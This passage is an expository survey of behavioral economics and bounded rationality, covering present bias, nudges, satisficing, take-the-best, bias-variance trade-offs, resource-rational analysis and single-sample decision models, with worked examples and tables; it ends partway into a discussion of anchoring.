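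The model of self-control with the single number beta is Thaler's example. A person at time 0 values a stream of utilities as

$$U_0 = u_0 + \beta\left(\delta u_1 + \delta^2 u_2 + \delta^3 u_3 + \dots\right)$$

The standard model already has $\delta$, which reduces the value of a reward a little for each period of delay. The new parameter $\beta$ reduces the value of everything that isn't immediate. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.7, a period is a week, and $\delta$ is so close to one that we can ignore it. Suppose also that a dollar is worth one unit of utility when it arrives. If this person is offered $100 now or $110 next week, they compare 100 with 77 and take the money now. If they are offered $100 in a year or $110 in a year and a week, they compare 70 with 77 and plan to wait. When the year is up, the $100 is immediate, so the first comparison applies and they take the $100 instead of waiting.

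With $\beta$ equal to one, the person would wait in both cases. So changing this one number produces a reversal that the standard model rules out. A $\beta$ below one also implies that people who know their own weakness will pay to limit their later choices, for example by locking up savings. An economist can estimate $\beta$ from one kind of choice and use it to predict another, which would be much harder with a general remark that people lack willpower.

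### Is the new agent still optimizing?

Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-If Behavioral Economics*, see this kind of extension as the problem. They argue that behavioral economists promised realism but kept Friedman's as-if defense. Someone who followed prospect theory literally would have to apply its formulas to every probability and outcome before comparing gambles. This takes more arithmetic than expected utility does, although the theory was supposed to describe people more realistically than homo economicus.

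Berg and Gigerenzer call the history a "repair program". Bernoulli saved the weighted average by transforming money, and Kahneman and Tversky saved it again by transforming probabilities. They say nobody made a sustained effort to find out how people choose between gambles. Berg and Gigerenzer make the same objection to the beta model, whose agent still searches through every possible plan for spending over time and picks the best. They also object to Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's 1999 model of fairness, in which people maximize a weighted sum of their own payoff and the gaps between it and other people's.

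The charge describes these models correctly, but how much that matters depends on what the models are for. An economist who wants to know how many people will buy insurance can accept an unrealistic account of their thinking if the forecasts are good. Berg and Gigerenzer's criticism is strong on this point too. Adding a parameter can only improve a model's fit to the data used to estimate it, so a better fit is weak evidence for the model. The economists Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked complained that Fehr and Schmidt used different parameter values for different data sets, when the real test was to fix the values and predict new data. Prospect theory's best-known parameters also did poorly when applied to the choice between $240 and a 25% chance of $1,000.

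Berg and Gigerenzer also say behavioral economists have produced almost no evidence that people who break the axioms end up poorer, sicker or less happy. The gym customers who overpaid for their visits did lose money, but they may have overestimated how often they would go, which is a mistaken belief and breaks no axiom of choice.

### Too many biases

Psychologists have documented dozens of biases but have no general rule for which one will apply. Critics object that economists can therefore explain anything after the fact. Suppose house prices have risen for five years. If buyers expect further rises, an economist can say they are extrapolating from the recent trend. If they expect a fall, the economist can say they are committing the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one outcome makes the opposite outcome more likely.

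Thaler agrees that this is a risk, but replies that evidence supports every bias on the list and that researchers have also found many of the laboratory results in the field. He adds that defenders of the rational model have their own loose explanation in transaction costs (the time and trouble of acting), which can account for almost any anomaly if nobody measures them.

The reply shows that the biases are real and that the other side has a similar problem, but it doesn't give economists a way to predict which of two opposing biases will have the larger effect. Rabin's approach does better, because an economist who has committed to a formula and a parameter value has to accept whatever it predicts in the next setting. Thaler seems to recognize this problem, since he wants the extensions to be testable as well as portable.

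### Finance: an ideal kept as a benchmark

The rational model should work in financial markets if it works anywhere. Traders who think a share is overpriced can sell it short, which means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later, at a profit if the price falls. A few well-informed traders might therefore keep prices sensible even if most investors were irrational. This reasoning underlies the efficient market hypothesis, which Thaler splits into two claims.

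He calls one of them "no free lunch", meaning that investors can't beat the market without taking extra risk. This is close to true. Michael Jensen found in the 1960s that professional fund managers did not beat the market on average, and they still don't. But economists disagree about why value stocks, which are cheap relative to the company's earnings or assets, have earned higher returns than other shares. Eugene Fama and Kenneth French attribute this to risk, while Thaler and others attribute it to mispricing.

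The other claim is that "the price is right", meaning that an asset's price equals its true value. This does not follow from prices being hard to predict, although many economists thought it did. Thaler points out that a toddler's path around a playground is also unpredictable, and nobody thinks the toddler is following an optimal plan.

Testing whether a stock's price is right is difficult because nobody knows the true value of a company like Apple. Closed-end funds are an exception. A closed-end fund raises money once and invests it, and afterwards investors can buy and sell its shares only on an exchange. The fund reports what its holdings are worth, so anyone can compare that value with the price of its shares.

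One such fund, the Herzfeld Caribbean Basin Fund, has the ticker symbol CUBA. It owned no Cuban securities, because none were traded and American companies could not legally do business in Cuba. About 69% of its money was in US stocks and most of the rest in Mexican ones. For years its shares had sold for 10–15% less than its holdings were worth. In December 2014 President Obama announced that he would relax relations with Cuba. The value of the holdings barely moved, but the share price jumped to a 70% premium. Investors who could have bought $100 of assets for $90 were now paying $170. The premium remained substantial for months and took about a year to disappear.

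This clearly proves that a price can be wrong even when the correct figure is public. But CUBA is only one fund with an unusual name, and Thaler concedes that nobody can prove that technology shares in the late 1990s or house prices in the 2000s were mispriced. He has some sympathy for a looser standard that the economist Fischer Black proposed in 1986. It counts a market as efficient if prices are between half and twice the true value, so CUBA would have met it even at a 70% premium.

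Thaler calls the efficient market hypothesis essential to research on finance, because without it researchers would have had no benchmark to compare anomalies with. The standard model of investment has been useful in the same way. In 1985 Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott calculated that, under the model, stocks should return at most 0.35% a year more than safe assets. Historically they had returned around 6% more, and economists have been trying to explain the difference ever since. The efficient market hypothesis becomes dangerous when policymakers treat it as a fact rather than a benchmark. Thaler thinks regulators should have tightened mortgage lending in cities where house prices had risen furthest above rents, but officials who believe bubbles are impossible have no reason to do that.

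### Defaults and retirement saving

Governments adopted behavioral economics mainly through nudges, which change how a choice is presented without removing any options. Thaler and the law professor Cass Sunstein popularized the idea in a 2008 book, and more than 200 "nudge units" now exist around the world.

The best-known nudge is automatic enrollment in a pension plan. In 1999 an American company began enrolling new employees unless they opted out. Previously, they had to fill in a form to join. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea compared employees hired before and after the change and found that the share who joined within their first year was 49% before and 86% after. A form that takes minutes to complete should hardly affect whether homo economicus joins, because years of employer contributions and tax savings are at stake.

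Getting people to join is easier than getting them to save enough. Many plans started employees at 3% of pay, and some people who would have chosen a higher rate stayed there. Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi designed Save More Tomorrow, a program in which employees agree to save more later, ideally each time they get a raise. At the first company to try it, participants more than tripled their savings rates in three years, though they had chosen to take part.

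People might also offset higher pension contributions by saving less elsewhere. Raj Chetty and colleagues checked this with Danish records covering 41 million person-years. They looked at workers whose pension contributions rose by an average of 5.64% of pay when they moved to employers with more generous plans. The workers cut their own contributions by only 0.56% of pay and left their other saving almost unchanged.

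More recent American estimates are much less encouraging. In 2024 James Choi, David Laibson and colleagues studied nine company plans and tracked savings for longer. Employees often changed jobs, sometimes before they had a right to keep their employer's contributions, and many withdrew their savings when they left. Many also opted out of scheduled contribution increases. Accounting for all this, they estimated that automatic enrollment raises long-run saving by 0.6% of income, and automatic increases by another 0.3%. The early enrollment figures correctly measured how many people joined a plan, but that is a poor guide to how much they will have at retirement.

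### Nudges in journals and in government

The average effect of nudges in general depends heavily on which trials researchers count. In 2022 Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared randomized trials published in academic journals with 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two large nudge units in the United States. The nudges in the journals raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points. Those in the nudge units' trials raised it by an average of 1.4 points, which was 8% higher than the share among people who were not nudged.

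DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. In a small trial, only a large effect can be clearly distinguished from chance, so journals that mostly publish clear results will select the small trials that happened to find large effects. The government sample avoids this problem because it includes every trial the two units ran. Most of the remaining gap came from differences in the nudges.

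A dispute in the same year was about the same problem. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 published studies and, after a correction, put the average effect of a nudge at 0.43 standard deviations, which is small to medium by convention. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalyzed the data with a method that adjusts for missing studies and estimated an effect of 0.04, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14.

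The title of Maier and colleagues' reply, "No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias", is easy to misread, because an average over reminders, food labels and pension defaults can be close to zero while some of them work well. The jump from 49% to 86% is far too large to be a product of selective publication. The government trials are a better guide to ordinary nudges, and they show a small but real effect. A reworded letter costs almost nothing, so it can be worth sending even if only one or two more people in a hundred respond. But an agency that relied on the published average would get about a sixth of the effect it expected.

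## Limited computation: satisficing and simple heuristics

The agents in prospect theory and the beta model have unusual tastes, but they still find the best option by those tastes. Herbert Simon dropped that assumption in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He wrote that there was no evidence that people facing a complex choice do, or could do, the calculations the standard theory requires. They would have to foresee every outcome of every option and put a value on each.

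Simon's agent only sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. The boundary between them is its aspiration level, a term he took from psychology. In 1956 he named this way of choosing satisficing. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, summarize it as a procedure:

1. Set an aspiration level.
2. Examine options until one meets the level, and choose that one.
3. If no option meets it within a fixed period, change the level and go back to step 2.

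Simon's main example is a person selling a house, who has to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. Suppose she accepts nothing below $280,000 at first and lowers that minimum by $10,000 after every two offers she refuses.

| Offer | Lowest price she will take | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $251,000 | $280,000 | refuse |
| $266,000 | $280,000 | refuse |
| $259,000 | $270,000 | refuse |
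| $268,000 | $270,000 | refuse |
| $262,000 | $260,000 | accept |

She sells for less than two of the offers she turned down. With more information she could have done better. Say she knew that each offer was equally likely to fall anywhere between $240,000 and $280,000, and that she would have to take the third one whatever it was. The third offer is worth $260,000 on average, so she should accept the second if it is higher than that. Before she sees the second offer, she can therefore expect to get

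$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 270{,}000 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 260{,}000 = 265{,}000$$

and she should accept the first offer only if it beats $265,000. With the offers in the table, she would have sold for $266,000.

The optimal seller also has an aspiration level that falls over time. But to calculate it she needs to know how likely every future offer is, and Simon thought that real sellers rarely know this. They start with a high aspiration level and adjust it as they see offers. Aspirations can rise when good options turn out to be easy to find.

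Used-car dealers seem to set prices this way. Artinger and colleagues describe a 2016 study of an online market in which nearly all dealers started with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals until the car sold. This explains why a dealer may ask less for one of two nearly identical cars if it has been on the lot longer.

Simon's 1956 paper turned to the environment. He imagined a creature that wanders at random until it sees food and then heads straight for it. Suppose one spot in 10,000 has food, each step brings 1,000 new spots into view, and the creature can take 100 steps before it starves. Its chance of seeing no food in that time is

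$$0.9999^{100{,}000} \approx 0.000045$$

or about 1 in 22,000. In that environment a smarter creature would gain almost nothing. If food were a hundred times rarer, the same creature would starve about nine times in ten. Simon later compared rational behavior to a pair of scissors, with the mind's computing ability as one blade and the structure of the environment as the other.

### Playgrounds, chess and computers

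In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalled that his doubts began with a field study in Milwaukee in 1934–35. The school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds together. Their managers agreed on the goals but kept fighting over how to divide money between maintenance and play supervision. According to textbook economics, they should have shifted money between the two until the last dollar spent on each did equal good. They couldn't, because nobody could measure the good that a dollar did. The public works manager saw a playground as a patch of green in a gray city, and the recreation manager saw it as a place where adults helped children play.

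Chess was a cleaner case because its rules are known exactly and the only difficulty is computation. Simon estimated that, from the middle of a game, the next eight moves by each side can be played in about $10^{24}$ ways. He tried looking only for a line of play that led to a clearly won position whatever the opponent did. In the two positions he tested, this left fewer than 100 lines to examine.

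Computers made limited computation a practical problem. After the Second World War, researchers who advised companies on production and inventory needed methods that a desk calculator or an early computer could carry out. They could find the best answer for a simplified version of the business or an acceptable answer for a more realistic one. In 1955 and 1956, Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. It could not try every possible proof, so it used rules of thumb to choose which steps to try. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. The program came too late to prompt the 1955 paper, but it showed that a very selective search could solve problems that people find hard.

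Economists had an answer to satisficing in George Stigler's 1961 model, in which a buyer keeps searching until the expected gain from another look no longer covers its cost. This made search part of ordinary maximization. Simon objected that it gives the buyer even more to calculate, a problem that later models of the effort of thinking also had to face.

### Heuristics as sources of error

A heuristic is a simple rule for judging or choosing that ignores part of the available information. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge probabilities and quantities with a few heuristics that usually work but lead to predictable errors.

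Tversky and Kahneman asked 95 students which of two hospitals would have more days in a year when over 60% of the babies born were boys. One hospital had about 45 births a day and the other about 15. The smaller hospital would have more, about 55 such days against 25, because proportions vary more in small samples. But 53 students said the numbers would be about the same, and the rest split evenly between the two hospitals. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to representativeness, meaning that people judge how likely a sample is by how closely it resembles its source, and sample size doesn't affect the resemblance.

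Tversky and Kahneman judged people's answers by logic and probability theory and counted any departure as an error. Simon wanted to know how people cope when nobody can calculate the best answer, and he wrote in 1985 that "bounded rationality is not irrationality." Behavioral economists often trace their field to his work, but Artinger and colleagues note that Tversky and Kahneman did not connect their research to his until 1981.

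### The trouble with Linda

The argument over norms centered on a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Is it more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement? In one version, 85% of 142 students chose the second description. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so

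$$P(T \text{ and } F) = P(T) \times P(F \mid T) \le P(T)$$

where $T$ stands for bank teller and $F$ for feminist.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer denied that this was an error. On one view, the laws of probability apply only to how often something happens in a long series, not to a single person like Linda. "Probable" can also mean "plausible" in everyday English, and "feminist bank teller" is the more plausible story. The results changed when researchers asked about frequencies. In 1988 Klaus Fiedler asked people to imagine 100 women who fit the description and say how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. 22% gave the larger number to feminist bank tellers, compared with 91% who rated "feminist bank teller" as more probable in the usual version.

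Tversky and Kahneman had already reported a similar drop, from 65% to 25%, for a question about heart attacks. They thought that counting people made it easier to see that one group contained the other. They also pointed out that people talk about the chances of single events all the time.

Their best evidence comes from a repeatable bet that doesn't require anyone to interpret the word "probable". They offered students $25 if a chosen sequence appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces (G) and two red ones (R). Two of the options were RGRRR and GRGRRR. The longer sequence is the shorter one with a G in front, so it can't appear unless the shorter one does too. Yet 65% bet on the longer one, probably because its extra G makes it look more like what this die would produce.

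Frequency questions don't always remove the error either. In 2001 Kahneman ran experiments with Ralph Hertwig, a colleague of Gigerenzer, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and the error still appeared under some frequency wordings. Subramanya Prasad Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated part of that work in 2021 with 1,032 people and found the error for Linda but not for James, another invented character. So the original 85% partly reflects how Tversky and Kahneman asked the question, but the error is real, and nobody can yet reliably predict which descriptions will produce it.

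Gigerenzer also complained that labels such as "representativeness" were too vague to test. A psychologist can apply the label after seeing people's answers, but would have to define resemblance before programming a computer to judge by representativeness. His own group began writing heuristics as exact procedures.

### Take-the-best

Some of these procedures come from watching people and animals. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) reports that a dog chasing a Frisbee keeps it at a constant angle in its field of view. This heuristic describes what the dog actually does and predicts its path to the catch, whereas Friedman would have said that the dog runs as if it had calculated the flight path.

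The group's best-known heuristic, take-the-best, is for deciding which of two things is larger, such as the population of two cities. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, set out the steps:

1. If you recognize only one of the cities, choose it. If you recognize neither, guess.
2. If you recognize both, think of the most reliable clue to size that you haven't tried yet.
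3. If one city has the feature and the other doesn't, or you don't know whether it does, stop and choose the city that has it.
4. Otherwise go back to step 2. If you run out of clues, guess.

A clue's validity is how often it points to the larger city in pairs where only one city has the feature. In Germany, being the national capital has a validity of 100%, having hosted an exposition 91% and having a major-league soccer team 87%. Suppose neither city is the capital, both have hosted expositions, and only one has a team. Take-the-best chooses the city with the team without checking the remaining clues, even if the other city has all the remaining features, including a university and an intercity train.

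Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested take-the-best on all 3,403 pairs of Germany's 83 largest cities. They simulated people who recognized different numbers of cities and knew different amounts about them, and compared the rule with methods that used every clue. One was multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weights the clues to best fit the data, allowing for overlap between them. Averaged over all levels of knowledge, take-the-best was right 65.8% of the time and regression 65.7%. Take-the-best looked up about 6 of the 20 pieces of information for each pair.

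This tie is less impressive because finding the best clue hardly mattered in this task. A version that tried the clues in random order still scored 64.7%. Take-the-best beat two simpler weighting methods by more than three points, but only because those methods sometimes chose a city the person had never heard of. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein added the recognition step to them, the gap disappeared.

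Recognition also made ignorance useful. In the simulations, cities that people recognized were larger than ones they didn't in 80% of comparisons, a figure based on a survey of 26 Chicago students. Someone who recognizes half the cities and knows nothing else about them can use recognition in about half the pairs and has to guess in the rest:

$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.65$$

Someone who recognizes every city but knows nothing else about them gets only 50%.

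### From fitting to prediction

A more basic limitation of the city contest was that it tested both methods on the same data used to fit them. Regression used the actual populations to set its weights, and take-the-best used the true ranking of the clues. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran a harder test on 20 data sets, with subjects ranging from school dropout rates to house prices. They fitted each method to half of the cases and used it to predict the other half. They also tested tallying, which counts the clues in favor of each option and weights them equally.

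| Method | Clues used, on average | Correct on cases already seen | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fit the old cases best but predicted the new ones worst. Later comparisons used stronger competing methods. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005) report that take-the-best nearly always predicted better than more complex decision trees on the city task when the methods learned from only a small sample.

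Gigerenzer and his coworkers produced much of this evidence, so results from skeptics are especially convincing. Marketing managers often assume that a customer who hasn't bought anything for a certain number of months won't come back. Artinger and colleagues recount that Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim set out to show that a statistical model predicts better than this rule. In data from three industries, the rule did as well as the model or better.

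Their review is less convincing on elections. It praises Allan Lichtman's rule for predicting American presidential elections, which counts how many of 13 conditions are against the party in power, and credits it with getting every result right since 1984. In 2024 Lichtman used the rule to predict a win for Kamala Harris, who lost. Even a perfect record over ten elections would have been weak evidence, because many of them were easy to predict.

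### Why ignoring information can help

Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, explain these results with an idea from statistics. Imagine fitting one method to many different samples from the same source. Its average squared error on new cases has three parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

Bias is the gap between the method's average prediction and the truth. Variance measures how much its predictions change from sample to sample. Noise is the variation in the data that no method can predict.

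Suppose a feature adds 2 units to the quantity we are predicting, but we don't know this and have to estimate its effect from measurements whose errors have a standard deviation of 10 units. The average of $n$ measurements has no bias, but its variance is $100/n$. Treating the effect as zero has no variance, but its squared bias is $2^2 = 4$. With 100 measurements, the average has an expected squared error of 1, so it is better to use it. With 10 measurements, that error rises to 10, and we predict better by ignoring the feature even though it matters. The two methods are equally accurate at 25 measurements.

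Regression has to estimate a weight for every clue, along with the overlaps between them, and in a small sample many of these estimates are poor. Take-the-best only has to rank the clues, so it has fewer estimates to get wrong. Its bias depends on the environment. If the correct weights for four clues are 8, 4, 2 and 1, the later clues combined can never outweigh an earlier one, and stopping at the first difference gives the same answer as adding up all the weighted clues. If the correct weights are equal, take-the-best will sometimes follow one clue when the other three favor the other option.

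But this doesn't show that ignoring information is the best policy. In 2018 Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love proved that take-the-best and tallying are extreme cases of a family of statistical methods that has ordinary regression at the other end. Methods in between, which use all the clues but trust the data less than regression does, predicted best in all their simulations. The example with 10 measurements shows why. Multiplying the estimate by 0.29 gives an error of

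$$0.29^2 \times 10 + 0.71^2 \times 4 \approx 2.9$$

which beats both using the full estimate (10) and ignoring the feature (4). Finding the right multiplier takes some knowledge of how large and how noisy the effect is, so a person in a hurry may still be better off with the heuristic. Heuristics have beaten methods that trust a small sample too much, which is a narrower victory than one over statistics in general.

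### Which rule, and when

Economists who replaced the ideal agent with these rules would lose a great deal. Simon called the classical theory "strikingly simple and beautiful" and admitted that his own lacked that simplicity. An economist who assumes perfect rationality can predict what people will do from their goals and circumstances alone, without observing them. To predict what a satisficer will do, we also need to know their aspiration level and the order in which they consider the options. Sometimes circumstances set that order, as when a house seller receives offers one after another. But a chess player who could force checkmate in two ways will take whichever one they notice first, and Simon said that no theory predicted which that would be.

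Field studies of companies made the problem worse. They fitted Simon's general picture, but decision procedures differed between companies, and even between situations within the same company. Simon conceded that researchers did not quite know what to do with this variation.

Gigerenzer's group speaks of an "adaptive toolbox", a collection of heuristics for different kinds of problem. The term doesn't explain how a person chooses among them. In a 2020 study of taxi drivers by Artinger, Gigerenzer and Perke Jacobs, a fixed rule best predicted when most drivers would stop work. Some quit after a certain number of hours and others after earning a certain amount, but the researchers could only speculate about why a driver used one rule rather than the other. People also don't always follow the heuristics. In 2003 Ben Newell and David Shanks found that many subjects kept paying for information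 after they had a clue that was enough to make the decision under take-the-best.

If people chose a heuristic by calculating how well each one would do, they would be back to the calculations that heuristics are supposed to avoid. A more promising explanation is that they learn which one to use. In 2006 Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto had people judge repeatedly which of two companies was more creditworthy and told them each time whether they were right. People's choices moved toward whichever strategy worked better, take-the-best or adding up all the clues. A simple model in which people repeat whatever has worked described this well. But the model begins with a list of strategies that Rieskamp and Otto supplied, and it needs many rounds of feedback, so it explains little about how someone chooses a pension or a career for the first time.

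## Optimization under cognitive costs: resource rationality

While Gigerenzer's group was writing out heuristics one at a time, other cognitive scientists were bringing optimization back for a practical reason. Many different mental processes can produce the same behavior, so a psychologist who sees only the behavior has too many candidates. Assuming that the mind does its job well rules out some of them.

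The psychologist John Anderson, in *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990), called this approach rational analysis. It has six steps:

1. Specify what the mental process is for.
2. Model the environment it is adapted to.
3. Assume as little as possible about limits on computing power.
4. Work out the best behavior for that goal in that environment.
5. Compare it with what people do in experiments.
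6. If the predictions are wrong, revise the assumptions and start again.

Anderson and Lael Schooler applied this to forgetting in 1991 by studying how often words came back in *New York Times* headlines. The longer a word had been absent, the less likely it was to appear the next day, and that likelihood fell along the same kind of curve as people's memory. A memory system that kept the information most likely to be needed easiest to recall would therefore forget much as people do.

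Anderson's approach is close to Friedman's as-if defense, but it relies on evolution and learning instead of competition. He could predict the shape of the forgetting curve without knowing how the brain stores memories.

### Bayesian crowds

Over the next two decades, rational analysis spread mainly through Bayesian models. In these models people start with a prior, a set of beliefs about how likely each hypothesis is, and update it with Bayes' rule:

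$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

where $h$ is a hypothesis and $d$ is the data. Suppose that cakes need 30, 60 or 90 minutes, each equally often. Someone picks a cake at random, looks at it at a random moment of its baking, and reports that it has been in the oven for 45 minutes. That rules out 30. A given minute makes up 1/60 of the baking time of a 60-minute cake and 1/90 of a 90-minute one, so

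$$P(60 \mid 45) = \frac{1/60}{1/60 + 1/90} = 0.6$$

In 2006 Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people questions like this about cakes, films, poems and the reigns of pharaohs. The median answers were close to those of a Bayesian who knew the real statistics. But Mozer, Pashler and Homaei pointed out in 2008 that the medians describe the group rather than each person. They could account for the results by assuming that each person knew of only about two examples.

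The spread of the answers supports them. Anyone paid for an exact answer about the cake should say 60 every time. If people instead say 60 about 60% of the time and 90 about 40% of the time, the group's answers match the right probabilities even though each person is close to guessing. Griffiths and Tenenbaum's subjects varied in roughly this way.

### The best program for a given machine

Artificial intelligence researchers had trouble with the ideal agent because they were trying to build it. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) gives the example of a chess program that always finds the right move but takes $10^{50}$ times too long, so it loses on time. A program could first work out how long to think about each move, but that is often harder than choosing the move.

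Their solution was to optimize the program instead of the move. The perfectly rational agent follows the best of all possible rules for turning observations into actions:

$$f^* = \arg\max_{f} V(f, E)$$

Here $V$ is the expected utility of following rule $f$ in the environments $E$. A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program that its machine can run:

$$l^* = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, E)$$

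where $M$ is the machine and $L_M$ is the set of programs that fit on it. One of those programs must be at least as good as the rest, so some program always meets the standard. Finding it is another matter. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number about 20 million digits long. Russell and Subramanian wrote that they were "not yet ready to announce the identity" of the best chess player among them.

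They could solve simpler cases, such as a machine that must read the address on each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds, and the machine has three ways of reading an address:

| Time needed | Value of the answer | Chance of finishing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.2 | 80% | 0.16 |
| 5 seconds | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
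| 7 seconds | 0.7 | 30% | 0.21 |

With these numbers, the five-second method is the best one to use, even though it isn't the most accurate, and running several methods in turn does no better. If the machine knew it had eight seconds, it should use the slowest method. If there were no deadline but each second reduced the payoff by a fixed amount $c$, it should use the method with the highest $q - ct$, where $q$ is the value of the answer and $t$ is the time needed.

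### Charging people for thinking

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, applied the same idea to people. Resource rationality means making the best use of limited mental resources, with the cost of thinking counted. For a single decision, the best heuristic is

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H} \Big( E[u(\text{result}) \mid h] - E[\text{cost}(h)] \Big)$$

where $H$ contains only the heuristics that a human brain can carry out. The cost is the value of whatever else the person could have done with the same time and attention. A researcher who uses the method goes through five steps:

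1. Describe the problem that a mental ability solves, and the ideal solution.
2. Propose the basic operations that the mind could use, and what each one costs.
3. Find the procedure, built from those operations, with the best balance of accuracy and cost.
4. Test its predictions against people's answers and response times.
5. Revise the assumptions and repeat, or stop if they are already realistic enough.

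Resource rationality offers a reason, missing from Gigerenzer's toolbox, why one heuristic suits a situation better than another. Andrew Caplin and colleagues showed in 2011 that Simon's satisficing, with an adjustable aspiration level, is the best strategy for certain problems in which information is costly. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* describes a method that uses a computer to derive the best heuristics for choosing between gambles when every look at a payoff has a cost. In 2017 an earlier method by Lieder, Paul Krueger and Griffiths found heuristics that psychologists already knew, including take-the-best, and some new ones.

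### Who decides how long to think?

Counting the cost of thinking seems to give people even more to calculate, which was Simon's objection to Stigler's model of search. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) describes an agent that chooses a computation $c$ to maximize

$$\max_a E_{p_c}[u(x)] - \text{cost}(c)$$

where $a$ is an action, $x$ is its outcome and $p_c$ stands for the beliefs that the agent would have after the computation. To choose well, it has to judge what each computation would reveal before carrying it out. Making that judgment takes thought too, and so does deciding how much thought to give it.

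Russell and Subramanian stop this regress by having the designer choose the program in advance. In Lieder and Griffiths's account, evolution, childhood development and learning take the designer's place. A person follows a simple rule without having to solve the equation that defines which rule is best.

That answers Simon's objection, but only if evolution and learning find good rules. In a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's article, the neuroscientist Wei Ji Ma and the economist Michael Woodford complained that it did not explain how they would. Nobody can learn the exact statistics of an environment from limited experience, especially if the environment keeps changing. Lieder and Griffiths accept that people may need heuristics for choosing heuristics, and so will sometimes act too hastily and sometimes think for too long. This ends the regress but does not guarantee that people make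 the best use of their minds.

*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) presents a framework in which agents also choose how much mental capacity to acquire at a cost. The modeler can solve the agent's decision problem, but that doesn't explain how the agent comes to act on the solution.

### One sample or many

The guesses about cakes look less foolish once we account for the time and effort that thinking takes. In *One and Done*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) calculated how good a decision can be when it rests on very few mental samples. A sample is one imagined case, and cases come to mind in proportion to their probability. A driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel might imagine one possible state of the traffic and take whichever route is faster in it.

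Let $p$ be the probability that the bridge is faster. A driver who uses one sample takes the bridge with probability $p$ and the tunnel otherwise, and is right with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. If $p$ is 0.7, that is 58%, compared with 70% for a driver who always takes the bridge. When every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, one sample is right on average

$$\int_0^1 \left[p^2 + (1-p)^2\right] dp = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

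of the time. With three samples, the majority favors the bridge with probability $q = 3p^2 - 2p^3$, and the driver is right with probability $qp + (1-q)(1-p)$, which averages 70%. A perfect calculation of $p$ gives 75%. The first sample therefore brings two-thirds of the possible improvement over a coin flip.

Now suppose someone earns $1 for each right answer and nothing for a wrong one. Acting on a decision takes 3 seconds and each sample takes 0.3 seconds.

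| Samples per decision | Decisions per minute | Correct | Earnings per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 50% | $10.00 |
| 1 | 18.2 | 67% | $12.12 |
| 3 | 15.4 | 70% | $10.77 |
| 25 | 5.7 | 74% | $4.23 |

One sample earns the most. In general, one sample beats guessing when acting takes more than 3 times as long as sampling, and it beats three samples when acting takes less than 39 times as long. If each wrong answer costs $1, the limit of 39 falls to 9. (Vul and colleagues give 2 instead of 3 and 10 instead of 9 because they calculated for a spaced set of ratios.) With that penalty, the person in the table should take three samples, which earn $6.15 a minute, compared with $6.06 for one.

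So the case for a single sample depends on how long a sample takes. Vul and colleagues suggest that it takes a few hundred milliseconds in experiments where each decision lasts a few seconds, but admit that "this is speculation."

Vul and colleagues did test one prediction, that people take more samples when more is at stake. In some experiments, people choose repeatedly between two levers, one that pays off, say, 70% of the time and another that pays off 30% of the time. Many people pull the better lever only about 70% of the time, as they would if they took one sample before each pull. People who took more samples would choose it more often. The researchers estimated the number of samples from people's choices in 25 earlier studies and compared it with how much money people could gain by always choosing the better lever. The correlation was 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28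 to 0.81.

The model predicts this, but so does any theory in which people try harder for more money. The studies also differed in many other ways, and nobody observed the samples directly.

### Anchoring and planning

Experimenters can test the trade-off more directly by changing how much people lose by taking longer. They have done so with anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay close to a starting number. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman reported spinning a wheel of fortune in front of people and asking what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

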